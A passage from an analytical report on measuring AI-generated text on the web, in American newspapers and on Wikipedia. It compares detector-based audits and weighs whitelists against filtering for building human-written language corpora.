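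People can also buy links to rise in search results. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 32 almost identical sites, filled mostly with AI text, that linked to paying customers of a Russian link network called SAPE. Bought links probably don't get any site into the top 900 domains, but they could affect a list that goes further down the ranking.

### Accepting government and university sites

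Domain endings separate clean pages from contaminated ones better than link rank does. The next table compares the estimates from Visokay and colleagues with those that Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) produced for the Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*

| Ending | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Same, with an equal mix of pages | Bestvater and colleagues, samples from 2026 | Pages in the 2026 samples |
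|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 26.4% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .net | 20.4% | – | – | – |
| .org | 14.6% | 13.4% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 6.1% | 7.0% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 5.8% | 7.5% | 0.76% | 669 |

The two studies agree that .edu and .gov are much cleaner than .com, but their figures differ by a factor of three for .com and more than five for .edu and .gov. Although both used Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, their figures differ because they gave it different inputs and handled the results differently.

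Bestvater and colleagues took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots, however little text the pages had. According to the Pew Research Center's published methodology, they gave the detector all the text on each page, which would include menus and footers. Visokay and colleagues kept only the main text and excluded short pages, which removed about 42 percent of what Common Crawl had saved. They estimate that without these steps their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of English pages. That is much closer to the 10 percent that Bestvater and colleagues found in July 2026, though still higher.

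Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the detector's settings. Bestvater and colleagues chose a threshold to match Pangram's commercial program, and it flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5 percent of old English-only pages. A stricter setting flags fewer human pages but usually misses more AI text, and Bestvater and colleagues did not correct their share of flagged pages for the text it missed. The dates also differ slightly. Language would tend to make Bestvater and colleagues' share higher, not lower, because English pages have more AI text than others and only Visokay and colleagues included other languages.

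The lower figures for .edu and .gov also depend on very few flagged pages. The .gov rate of 0.76 percent comes from five flagged pages out of 669, and the .edu rate from 16 out of 1,571. A compiler should treat 1 percent as a minimum and plan for closer to 6 percent.

The rule's main drawback is its low coverage. The 2026 samples had fewer than six .edu and .gov pages for every hundred .com pages. Even if the four endings that Bestvater and colleagues counted were the only ones, .edu and .gov would make up just 4.5 percent of English pages.

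The people who write those pages are also unusual. Only governments in the United States can register a .gov address, and nearly all .edu addresses belong to American colleges. A rule that selects these endings would leave out British universities and the Zurich council. The resulting corpus would contain mostly American institutional prose, and might cover formal words such as "pursuant" much better than informal ones.

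### Old pages and new pages

A site looks cleaner if most of its pages are old. About 10 to 15 percent of the pages that Bestvater and colleagues sampled had a publication date in their code. In July 2026, the detector flagged 35 percent of those dated after ChatGPT's release, compared with 10 percent of all pages.

Neither study gives a separate rate for new pages on .edu or .gov sites. Suppose 6 percent of a university's pages contain AI text, and the university has published a quarter of its pages since ChatGPT came out. If all the AI text is on the new pages, their contamination rate is 24 percent. A compiler studying current language will mostly want those pages, so the audit should cover them separately.

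Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new sites. They used the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, to sample English pages that first appeared between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of at least 100 words from each page through Pangram's commercial AI-text detector. By the first half of 2025, about 35 percent of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

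They took no more than one page from each site, so the figure is a share of sites, not pages. This matters because some AI sites are very large. He and Govindan found 18 sites under one advertising account that had published more than 290,000 articles between them, each site on a narrow subject such as eggs. Each of these sites would count the same as a plumber's website in the sample.

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI text makes the web less varied. They used a program to convert each text into numbers representing its meaning, then compared pairs of sites. The average similarity was 0.0701 for AI sites, 33 percent higher than the 0.0526 for other sites. Identical texts score 1 on this scale, so two randomly chosen sites of either kind have little in common. Similarity was also higher in months with more AI text (correlation 0.47).

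This doesn't prove that chatbots narrow what people write about, because much AI text advertises something, and advertisements for similar services would resemble one another even if people wrote them. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 79.6 percent of sites with mostly AI text and 59.9 percent of others. Whatever the cause, a broad sample now contains more text on a narrower range of subjects, which can distort counts of topic words. Dolezal and colleagues also rated AI sites as about twice as positive in tone, which would affect counts of words for praise and complaint.

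They found no significant increase in factual errors or in similarity of style. But they had only 33 monthly averages and measured style by comparing three-character sequences in the texts, so they could easily have missed a modest change.

Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases that models overuse, including "delve", "tapestry" and "align with". In pages dated after ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose from about 12 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in 2026. Most of the increase had happened by late 2023, when the detector flagged less than 3 percent of .com pages, so AI text is unlikely to explain all of it. The early 2023 figure may be unreliable, because the first samples can have contained only a few pages published since the release.

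### Choosing sites or filtering pages

The alternative to a whitelist is to take a broad sample and remove every page that a detector flags. Figures from Visokay and colleagues allow a comparison of the two methods.

They estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages contain AI text. In their pooled tests, Open Pangram detected 72.5 percent of fully generated English texts and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of old English-only pages. At these rates, filtering 1,000 pages with Open Pangram would remove 238 of the 328 pages that contain AI text and 30 of the 672 human-written pages. The filter would keep over 95 percent of the human-written pages, but 90 of the 732 pages left, or about 12 percent, would still contain AI text.

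The next table compares this result with the two whitelists and with a better detector, discussed below. The whitelists' contamination rates cover pages in all languages, while the detectors' rates cover only English pages.

| Method | AI text in the pages kept | Human-written pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier by links | 11.6% | About 3% |
| .edu and .gov | About 6% | At most about 6% |
| Open Pangram | About 12% | 95.5% |
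| Pangram's commercial detector | About 6% | Nearly all |

A list of the best-linked sites is of little use, because the free detector leaves about the same share of AI text and keeps roughly thirty times as many human-written pages. A list of .edu and .gov sites leaves a smaller share of AI text than the detector does, but it also keeps far fewer human-written pages.

The calculation for the free detector makes several assumptions. It counts pages rather than words, although long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text. It applies a single false-positive rate to all English-only pages, but the rate on old pages was 7.9 percent in the top tier and 2.5 percent in the second-lowest tier. False positives also tend to cluster on particular domains, perhaps because the detector reacts to a site's template, so the lost human pages are not a random sample. The false-positive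 rate may have changed since 2022, especially if people have picked up phrases from chatbots.

The sensitivity is the least certain figure, ranging from 66 to 100 percent across the separate tests in English. Visokay and colleagues used a statistical model that also accounts for how the detectors behaved on web pages. It implies a sensitivity of about 93 percent on pages with English, even after allowing for a fall since 2021. At that sensitivity, only about 3.5 percent of the pages left after filtering would contain AI text.

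However, the estimate of 32.8 percent also depends on this high sensitivity. If Open Pangram catches only 72.5 percent of AI text, it missed more during the survey, and the same number of flags would imply that about 43 percent of English-only pages contain AI text. About 18 percent of the pages left after filtering would then contain it. So 12 percent is a reasonable middle figure, but the true one could be much lower or higher.

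A better detector changes the comparison more than any of these adjustments. On RAID, a large collection of test texts, Pangram's commercial program missed 4 percent of the AI texts that the free version caught and 36 percent of those the free version missed, which gives a sensitivity of about 87 percent. It flagged only two of the 20,100 old web pages, so it would remove almost no human writing. At a contamination rate of 32.8 percent, it would leave AI text in about 6 percent of the remaining pages, making them as clean as the .edu and .gov list.

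It also weakens the objection that filtering removes people who happen to write like a model. That problem is serious at a false-positive rate of 4.5 percent but small at 0.01 percent, provided the rate is still that low for people writing today.

The commercial detector's main drawback is cost. He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites with it, at 15 pages each, would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. A whitelist needs only a sample from each site, so a compiler with little money could afford to audit the candidates with the better detector and then collect everything from the sites that pass.

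A compiler can also combine a curated list with a detector. If Open Pangram catches 72.5 percent of the AI text on .edu sites and wrongly flags 2.2 percent of the human pages, as it did on old pages, filtering would reduce the contamination rate from 6.1 percent to just under 2 percent. That might suit someone who needs a small, very clean collection of formal English, such as a developer testing another detector, but the collection would still leave out writers like the rabbit breeder.

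### Languages other than English

Pages in languages other than English appear to contain less AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate the rate at 17.0 percent for pages with no English, about half the rate for English-only pages. The gap was under one percentage point in early 2023 and has grown to nearly 16. The gap remains when they compare pages with similar lengths, domain endings and link ranks.

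The exact rate for non-English pages is much less certain than for English ones, because Open Pangram caught only 36.3 percent of the AI text in the non-English tests. These tests used text from models of about 2023 and covered few languages, and more than half of the survey's non-English pages are in languages that none of the tests included. The non-English estimate ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 percent depending on how the model allowed the detector's accuracy to vary, while the English estimate hardly changed.

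Open Pangram is therefore a weak filter for non-English pages. Of 1,000 such pages, 170 would contain AI text, and Open Pangram would miss 108 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, about 12 percent of the pages left after filtering would still contain AI text, down from 17 percent. But on pages that mix English with another language, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5 percent in the old snapshots, so using it to filter them would discard more than a quarter of the human-written ones. These mixed-language pages make up a quarter of all pages in the survey.

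Other detectors do better. Pangram's commercial program caught 70.8 percent of the same non-English texts. Dolezal and colleagues found that it also separated human from AI text in French, Japanese, Mandarin and Spanish, whereas Binoculars failed completely in Japanese. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes a detector that compares how predictable a text is before and after shuffling. In a test of 18 languages, this detector missed an average of 8.7 percent of AI texts and flagged almost no human ones. Most of its competitors largely failed outside English, particularly in Chinese, Arabic and Greek, and in languages with many accented letters, such as Czech. The new detector's results also varied a lot between languages.

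Someone who reads the language has to choose the sites for a whitelist, even where weak detectors might make one more useful. The .gov and .edu endings are little help for Hungarian or Tamil. Visokay and colleagues grouped all national endings together, so their figures don't show whether government sites in other countries are as clean as American ones.

### Judging a whole site at once

Detectors make fewer mistakes about a site than about a single page, because errors on different pages tend to cancel out. He and Govindan built a system on this principle to find sites whose articles and other informational text are mostly AI-generated. It first discards pages that are too short, aren't continuous prose, or mostly repeat other pages on the site. It then runs Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages and gives the spread of scores to a simple classifier.

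They trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had saved in 2014, and on 1,172 copies of such sites in which they had replaced the main text with AI text. With one page per site, the classifier missed 15.2 percent of the AI sites. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5 percent and wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of the human ones. One of the flagged human sites hosts the Bible. The Bible appears many times in models' training data, so by Binoculars' measure it is as predictable as AI text.

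He and Govindan's system suits auditing a whitelist, where the usual decision is whether to accept a whole site, but it has two important gaps. First, they designed it to ignore sites where people write the text and a model only polishes it. Such sites would pass even if some of their pages were edited heavily enough to count as AI text. Second, it needs 15 suitable English pages per site. Of the 1,297,346 sites they sampled from Common Crawl, only 117,069 (about 9 percent) had enough. Small sites are the hardest to judge this way, and link-based rules also leave them out.

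Among sites that first appeared in the sample in late 2022, 2.0 percent were mostly AI text. The share rose to 25.0 percent for sites that first appeared in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9 percent for those from January to July 2026. In Bing's results for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, the share was 13.6 percent. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), an earlier report on the same project, put the share in search results at about 10 percent.

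The apparent decline in 2026 is probably not real. In September 2026, the website company Wix changed the AI tool that writes its customers' sites. He and Govindan made 67 sites with the new version, and their system missed all of them, as well as every site they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 660 pages they tested from the new Wix sites as AI-written. A compiler could therefore keep the method but replace Binoculars with Pangram's detector, which costs more.

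The results also suggest that personal sites and those of organisations are good places to look for human writing, since they rarely consist mostly of AI text. Businesses such as plumbers and clinics often fill their sites with it. This difference supports choosing small sites by hand, because neither link rank nor domain endings can pick them out.

Even a site with a long history can come to hold AI-written text. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14 percent had shifted clearly towards text that looks like AI. When He and Govindan shuffled the dates at random, only about 1 percent showed such a shift. Two-thirds of the AI sites in Bing's results had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. The writing on some had changed, while others had changed owners or come back into use after years of neglect. In 1997, CGS.org belonged to the Center for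 Governmental Studies, a non-profit. The site later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Its address still ends in .org, and any old links to the non-profit's home page would still count towards its PageRank.

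## American newspapers

Newspapers are an obvious choice for a whitelist because, unlike most websites, they employ editors who decide what to publish. Kane and colleagues put newspapers, especially their opinion pages, near the safe end of their ranking for this reason. A large 2025 audit suggests that newspapers vary too much in quality for a compiler to trust them as a group, and that at leading papers the opinion pages contain more AI text than the news.

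### An audit of 1,528 newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They started with 6,175 newspaper websites and dropped any they couldn't reach or that had no active RSS feed (a file listing a site's latest articles). About twice a week, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each remaining paper and ran them through Pangram's commercial detector. Two of the co-authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, created that detector.

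Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as mixed, or 9.1 percent in total. That is close to the one in ten that Bestvater and colleagues found among web pages a year later. In a mixed article, the detector attributes some passages to a person and others to a model. If all articles were equally long and models wrote half the words in the mixed ones, about 7.2 percent of the words would be AI text.

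The rate varied widely between groups of articles:

| Grouping | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Print circulation | Above 100,000: 1.7% | Below 100,000: 9.3% |
| Language | English: 8.0% | Other languages: 31.0% |
| State (English articles) | New Hampshire: 2.9% | Maryland: 16.5% |
| Topic | Conflict and war: 4.3% | Weather: 27.7% |
| Owner | Nash Holdings, Hearst: under 1% | Boone Newsmedia, CherryRoad Media: over 15% |

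Weather, science and technology, and health had the highest rates of AI use that Russell and colleagues highlight, but leaving them out would lower the overall rate only from 9.1 to 8.8 percent, because they make up just 5.5 percent of the articles. The topics with high rates also differ by owner. Advance Publications, which discloses its use of AI for weather reports, had an 81 percent rate for weather, while Boone had high rates for several topics, including 56 percent for lifestyle and leisure.

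### How reliable the labels are

The detector seems to rarely mistake human writing for AI text. It flagged five (0.1 percent) of the 5,029 opinion pieces that three national papers published before December 2022. Russell and colleagues also tested whether it reacts to certain topics rather than to AI text. They found no significant differences between topics in 2022 but clear ones in 2025. However, the detector flagged only five pieces in the 2022 test, so they had little chance of finding a difference.

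The researchers also compared Pangram with GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the first group and 392 of the second. At those rates, GPTZero would flag between 5.9 and 9.9 percent of the whole collection, depending on how it treated the mixed articles. The overall figure of 9.1 percent is therefore plausible but could be a few percentage points too high.

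Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of the detector, Pangram 4.1, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts and caught 96.7 percent of fully AI-generated texts. Several people, including Emi, worked on both studies.

The figures for other languages are less reliable, because the detector, Pangram, can miss machine translation. Russell and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate 300 of the English articles into 12 languages. Of the 100 that Pangram had labelled human in English, it flagged only four in Spanish. This suggests that machine translation did not cause the high rate in other languages. But a compiler who wants Spanish written by people would count all 100 translations as AI text, and Pangram missed 96 of them. Spanish articles make up about 80 percent of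 the flagged articles in other languages, and bilingual papers may well translate much of their news by machine. The true share of AI text in Spanish could therefore be well above what Pangram found.

### Three admission rules

Suppose a compiler has to choose between accepting all the newspapers, only the large ones, or only the large ones without their opinion pages.

If the compiler accepts all 1,528 papers in the collection, 9.1 percent of the articles contain AI text. The collection still leaves out three-quarters of the 6,175 websites, as well as papers that appear only in print.

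Accepting only newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 reduces the share of articles with AI text to 1.7 percent. Russell and colleagues don't say how many articles these newspapers published, and they found circulation figures for only 54.6 percent of the collection, so the exact number of articles this rule would remove is unknown. Working backwards from their statistical test gives roughly 18,000 articles from large newspapers, about 18 percent of those with a known circulation. If this estimate is right, the rule keeps about 19 percent of the human-written articles and removes about ten of them for every article with AI text it removes.

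The rule would also leave out most places. Russell and colleagues' comparison of individual papers included only 24 large ones, so even if each came from a different state, 26 states would have none. They don't break down languages or topics by circulation, but most of the Spanish, Portuguese, Vietnamese, French and Polish articles probably come from smaller papers. In the whole collection, about 6,200 articles in languages other than English passed the detector, and the rule might exclude nearly all of them. It would also exclude much of the reporting on school sports, town councils and other local matters that national papers rarely cover.

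The effect of dropping opinion pages is known only for the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. In summer 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of their opinion pieces and 0.7 percent of their news. The gap was widest at the *Post* (5.5 against 0.6 percent) and narrowest at the *Times* (2.9 against 1.8 percent). Opinion pieces made up between a quarter and a third of the three papers' articles, depending on whether Russell and colleagues' count of "all articles" includes them. A corpus without opinion pages would have much less argument and advice, less first-person writing, and less about politics, which is the subject of 57 percent of the opinion pieces but only 15 percent of the main collection.

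| Rule | Articles with AI text | Human-written articles kept | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 9.1% | All | None from the collection |
| Large papers | 1.7% | About 19% | Most local reporting, probably most Spanish |
| Large papers, no opinion | 0.7% at three papers, unknown elsewhere | Below 19%, exact share unknown | The same, plus argument and advice |

For English, filtering is better than the second rule. GPTZero flagged 2 percent of the articles that Pangram had passed. If GPTZero was right about those, a compiler who accepted every paper and removed the articles Pangram flagged would be left with about 2 percent AI text. The collection would be about as clean as the large papers and would keep nearly all the human-written articles. If the newer version really catches 96.7 percent of AI text, only about 0.3 percent of the collection would be AI text.

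Filtering has also become cheaper. Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose models can now detect AI text about as well as Pangram. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the human-written texts, and they put its cost at $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram's standard service. Checking all 186,507 articles with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $5,000.

### Choosing papers one at a time

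Circulation is a poor guide to an individual newspaper's rate of AI use. Among 750 smaller papers, the average rate was 8.5 percent, but half had rates below 3 percent, and at least one had a rate of 100 percent. Russell and colleagues found that one paper in the collection, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. At least one of the 24 large papers had a rate of nearly 25 percent. The difference between small and large papers was significant in a test comparing averages but not in one comparing ranks, because a minority of small papers with very high rates accounts for most of the gap.

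A compiler could audit each newspaper and accept the clean ones of any size. A limit of 3 percent flagged articles would keep about 375 of the smaller papers and much more of the country's local reporting. But the collection has only about 122 articles per paper, and a paper with none flagged could still have a true rate of 2.4 percent. Some papers would also pass by luck, so the compiler would need a fresh sample from the accepted papers to estimate how much AI text remains.

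### Sections, writers and reprinted text

Opinion pages contain more AI text mainly because of guest writers. Russell and colleagues examined 44,803 opinion pieces from the three national papers and found that the share with AI text rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. The detector flagged work by 219 of the 9,863 authors, and most of those 219 were occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5 percent. Kane and colleagues argue that opinion writers develop their own voice, which therefore seems true of columnists but not of guests. Accepting columnists and rejecting guest essays would keep some argumentative writing in the corpus with little AI text.

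More recent figures also suggest that guest writers are the problem. *AI writing already appearing on NYT, WSJ, WASHPOST opinion pages* (Mark, 2026) reports that Pangram labelled 10 of 310 guest pieces from one month as at least 80 percent AI. This figure comes from a blog post, so it is weaker evidence than the audit.

News reporters are harder to select individually. The detector flagged at least one article by 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the main collection (about 4 percent), but the average writer had only five articles, far too few for an audit.

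A writer's habits can also change quickly. Russell and colleagues collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters, nine of them with at least ten years' experience, who each had at least three articles flagged in 2025. The share of their articles with AI text rose from zero before ChatGPT to 16 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2025, when it ranged from 2 to 90 percent for individual reporters. These ten are not typical, because they were chosen for their flagged articles. But a compiler who had approved them based on their 2022 work would have let in a lot of AI text later.

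Even a reporter who never uses a chatbot can bring AI text into a newspaper by quoting it. Russell and colleagues ran the detector on the longer quotations in 30,462 articles. Of the articles labelled human-written, 3.4 percent contained a quotation that the detector classified as AI-generated. For example, the *Calexico Chronicle* quoted a polished statement about a grant for school gardens in an otherwise human-written article. This matters to linguists who treat newspaper quotations as a record of how people talk.

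AI text may also enter newspapers through press releases. In *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, Aerts (2026), writing for Pangram, reports that 48 percent of releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text, about twice the share a year earlier. A newspaper that reprints such releases will publish AI text even if its staff write everything else.

Newspapers also reprint articles from each other and from news agencies. Russell and colleagues found 16,580 articles that were exact or near copies of another article in the collection, most commonly from the Associated Press. Pangram labelled 3.1 percent of the exact copies as AI-generated, compared with 14.3 percent of the near copies, perhaps because some papers use AI to reword stories. Removing near copies would therefore reduce contamination a little and stop the agency's wording from being counted dozens of times.

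*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarises a separate audit of more than 40,000 news articles, which found AI text concentrated in introductions rather than conclusions. A compiler who samples only the start of each article would therefore collect more AI text than one who samples only the end. The audit also found the most AI use at local and college outlets, which is consistent with Russell and colleagues' figures for smaller papers.

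### Policies and disclosure

Anyone could apply an admission rule based on newspapers' published AI policies without running a detector, but few newspapers in one sample had such a policy. Russell and colleagues took 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under certain conditions and two banned it. Only seven of the articles disclosed AI use.

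Accepting only newspapers with an AI policy would therefore exclude almost all newspapers, and removing only articles that disclose AI use would miss more than 96 percent of those the detector flagged. The audit can't show whether policies reduce the use of AI, because it looked only at newspapers with at least one flagged article. But the two that banned AI, the *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily*, each had a flagged article.

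Even a strict policy is hard to enforce on guest writers. On November 25, 2026, the *New York Times*, which prohibits contributors from using generative AI, published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, ran it through the AI detector Pangram, which attributed more than 70 percent of the text to AI. Alpert denies using AI for this or any other piece, and says that the editors revised the essay with him over several rounds. A compiler can leave out a disputed essay without settling the dispute, because losing one essay barely affects a corpus. Accusing the author of breaking the rules would require much stronger evidence.

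Editors also disagree about what to allow. The *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece by the financier Stanley Druckenmiller, who told a reporter, "I write everything using AI now". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop*, the paper's opinion page embraced the submission. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nieman Lab then contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied said they would accept opinion pieces written by AI. Many of them may still accept some help from AI, so text that meets their standards may be unsuitable for a linguist. A compiler could use newspapers' policies to choose which papers to audit first, but would still need to audit them.

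### News in other languages

Audits of news outside the United States are scarce. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) trained a detector for Turkish and ran it on news samples from three outlets, one pro-government, one pro-opposition and one in between. It estimated that a language model had rewritten or revised about 2.5 percent of the articles from 2023 to January 2026. The pro-government outlet had the highest rate and the pro-opposition outlet the lowest. The overall rate did not clearly rise, even though chatbot use grew greatly over those years, so many of the detections may be false positives.

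*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) measured vocabulary instead of classifying articles. It compared text from 2020 and 2021 with text from 2023 and 2024 in WMT News Crawl, a collection of sentences from online newspapers.

To find the words that models overuse, he took up to 100,000 sentences per language from the earlier period and cut each roughly in half. He gave the first half to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and asked it to continue. Then he compared the first 12 words of the model's continuation with the first 12 of the real one. For each language, he selected the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most relative to people's use. He also chose 20 comparison words that the model and people used about equally often.

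He then counted both sets of words in 298 million sentences of news. On average, the overused words became 15.1 percent more common after ChatGPT's release, while the comparison words became 4.5 percent less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight:

| Language | Change in the overused words |
|---|---|
| Romanian | +88.9% |
| German | +70.8% |
| Czech | +49.7% |
| English | +25.5% |
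| Korean | −22.2% |
| Japanese | −29.9% |
| Persian | −33.2% |

All 34 changes were statistically significant, but in samples this large even a trivial change would be. The average rise was smaller, at 9.9 percent, when Juzek used the top 50 words instead of the top 20. The word list also depends on the model. In English, Google's Gemini's ranking only partly matched GPT-4.1-mini's (a correlation of 0.46), so the study may miss some words that Gemini spreads.

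### What a change in vocabulary can show

These increases can't be converted into contamination rates, as the figures for English show. The model used "emphasize" in 5,180 of 100,000 continuations, or about 4,300 times per million words. In the news, the word rose from 17.9 to 25.7 uses per million. If "emphasize" were as common in newspapers' AI text as in the model's continuations, a contamination rate of just 0.2 percent would explain the whole rise. The same calculation for "additionally", which rose from 15.2 to 22.6 per million, gives 2.2 percent. These two estimates for the same collection differ by a factor of more than ten. The calculation needs the model's word rates when it writes whole articles, but the experiment measured them when it finished half-sentences, where it probably uses words differently.

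The calculation also assumes that people's own usage stayed the same. If reporters have picked up "emphasize" from chatbots, the word could have risen by 43 percent without any AI text in the papers. Juzek cites evidence that people now use more of these words in unscripted speech, and he found that many of them were already rising slowly before ChatGPT. For this reason, he describes his results as correlational.

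The mix of newspapers in News Crawl also changes from year to year. If the later years contain more business news, for example, words such as "innovative" will become more common even if no writer uses them more often. Such changes may explain some of the falls in Persian, Japanese and Korean too.

One way to separate these causes would be to follow the same newspapers over time and compare those with little AI text to those with a lot. If "emphasize" rose just as much in the papers with little AI text, AI text could not be the main cause. This test isn't possible with News Crawl, which stores shuffled sentences without recording which newspaper each came from. Without that record, a compiler also can't audit individual papers or remove the bad ones, and single sentences are usually too short for a detector to classify. The compiler can only accept or reject a whole year of news in a given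 language. Anyone building a new collection of news should therefore keep each article whole, with its newspaper, section, author and date.

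## Wikipedia

Unlike News Crawl, Wikipedia has a public history for each page, with the date of every saved version and the name of the account that saved it. Almost every list of trusted sources includes Wikipedia. Speer used it for all 44 languages in wordfreq, and Kane and colleagues rank it as relatively safe. But anyone can edit it, so a compiler who uses it is relying on a great many strangers, some of whom paste in text from chatbots.

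### New articles in August 2024

In an early study, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two AI-text detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles of at least 100 words created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag at most 1 percent of a comparison set of 2,965 articles from before March 2022.

GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36 percent. Brooks and colleagues subtracted the 1 percent that it might flag by mistake, which left 4.36 percent. GPTZero had flagged 39 of the older articles, or 1.3 percent, and subtracting that instead gives just over 4 percent. Neither figure accounts for AI-generated articles that GPTZero missed. Brooks and colleagues had no articles that they knew to be AI-generated, so they could not measure the detector's sensitivity, and they present their estimate as a lower bound.

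Binoculars, the second detector, flagged 96 of the new articles, including 45 that GPTZero also flagged. If the two sets of flags were unrelated, only about five articles would be expected to appear in both by chance. Among the older articles, GPTZero flagged 39 and Binoculars flagged 31, with none in common. The detectors therefore seem to make mostly different mistakes, and their shared flags seem to reflect something real in the text.

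The overlap also gives a rough estimate of GPTZero's sensitivity, by the capture-recapture method. After subtracting the expected false positives, Binoculars correctly flagged about 66 articles, and GPTZero caught 45 of those, or 69 percent. If GPTZero catches the same share of all AI articles, the contamination rate is about 6 percent. But articles that are easy for one detector are probably easier for the other too, in which case GPTZero misses more than this and the true rate is higher.

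Working back from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report gives a figure of about 9 percent for all crawlable web pages in August 2024. That figure includes old pages, so new Wikipedia articles were probably much cleaner than new web pages.

Brooks and colleagues read the histories of the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight promoted a business, website or other organisation, and eight pushed a view on a divisive subject. One person had created five articles about Albanian history and, in an existing article, changed the result of a conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory". Other articles came from people who seemed to know a narrow subject, such as fungi, and used a model to write dozens of articles about it. AI text could therefore distort counts of some topic words far more than one would expect from its overall share. Most of the 45 already carried a warning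 from a moderator or a bot, so anyone compiling a dataset can remove some of the AI text by skipping pages with such warnings.

The study also covered three other editions:

| Edition | New articles tested | Flagged by at least one detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,909 | 207 | 7.1% |
| Italian | 3,003 | 206 | 6.9% |
| German | 3,907 | 249 | 6.4% |
| French | 3,138 | 174 | 5.5% |

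Up to two percentage points of each share could be mistakes, because each of the two detectors could wrongly flag 1 percent of articles. Both detectors were built mainly for English and probably miss more in other languages, so the lower shares outside English don't show that those editions are cleaner. One contributor created 57 of the flagged Italian articles and noted that they were translations from French Wikipedia. Without them, the Italian share would be 5.0 percent.

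### From new articles to the whole encyclopedia

The rate of AI text among new articles is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole encyclopedia, because most articles are older than ChatGPT. If a tenth of an edition's articles are newer, and 6 percent of those are AI text, then AI articles make up only 0.6 percent of the edition, and a smaller share of its text if new articles are shorter than old ones. Editors also delete some of them later. But people add AI text to old articles too, which a survey of new articles does not measure.

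In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in word frequencies. They used articles from eight subject areas, from art to sports, as they stood on January 1 of each year from 2018 to 2025. Each area had between 31,132 and 55,121 articles.

To learn which words a model favours, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise passages from Featured Articles, which Wikipedia's editors have picked as its best. They then estimated how much revision would explain the changes in word frequency in real articles. For example, if a word becomes twice as common when the model revises a text, and 1 percent more common in a subject area, the model could have revised 1 percent of that area's text. They combined many words in this way, giving more weight to words they expected to change more. They also fitted a straight line to the estimates for 2018 to 2022 and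 subtracted it, so that slow changes in Wikipedia's own style would not count as AI text.

By this measure, models had influenced about 1 percent of the text in some subject areas. The figure is uncertain, because it changes with the choice of words and the line is based on only five yearly versions. As with the excess-word method, some of the apparent influence may come from people who have picked up the model's words. The evidence from grammar is mixed. The model's revisions contained fewer auxiliary verbs, and these became slightly rarer in real articles between 2020 and 2025. The model also used the passive less often, but the passive did not become rarer in real articles.

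Wiki Education, which trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19 percent of the English edition's new active editors. In January 2026, its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reported that Pangram had flagged 178 (5.8 percent) of the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022. All 178 were created after ChatGPT's release.

Wiki Education began warning participants in the second half of 2025. According to its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the flagged share of students' additions peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10 percent. That figure includes drafts and exercises, which account for most of the flags. In the second half of 2025, only 314 of 1,406 alerts concerned live articles. A compiler should therefore take only live articles, not drafts or users' personal pages. These students had training and supervision that most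 new editors lack, so their figures can't represent new editors in general.

### Rules and how editors enforce them

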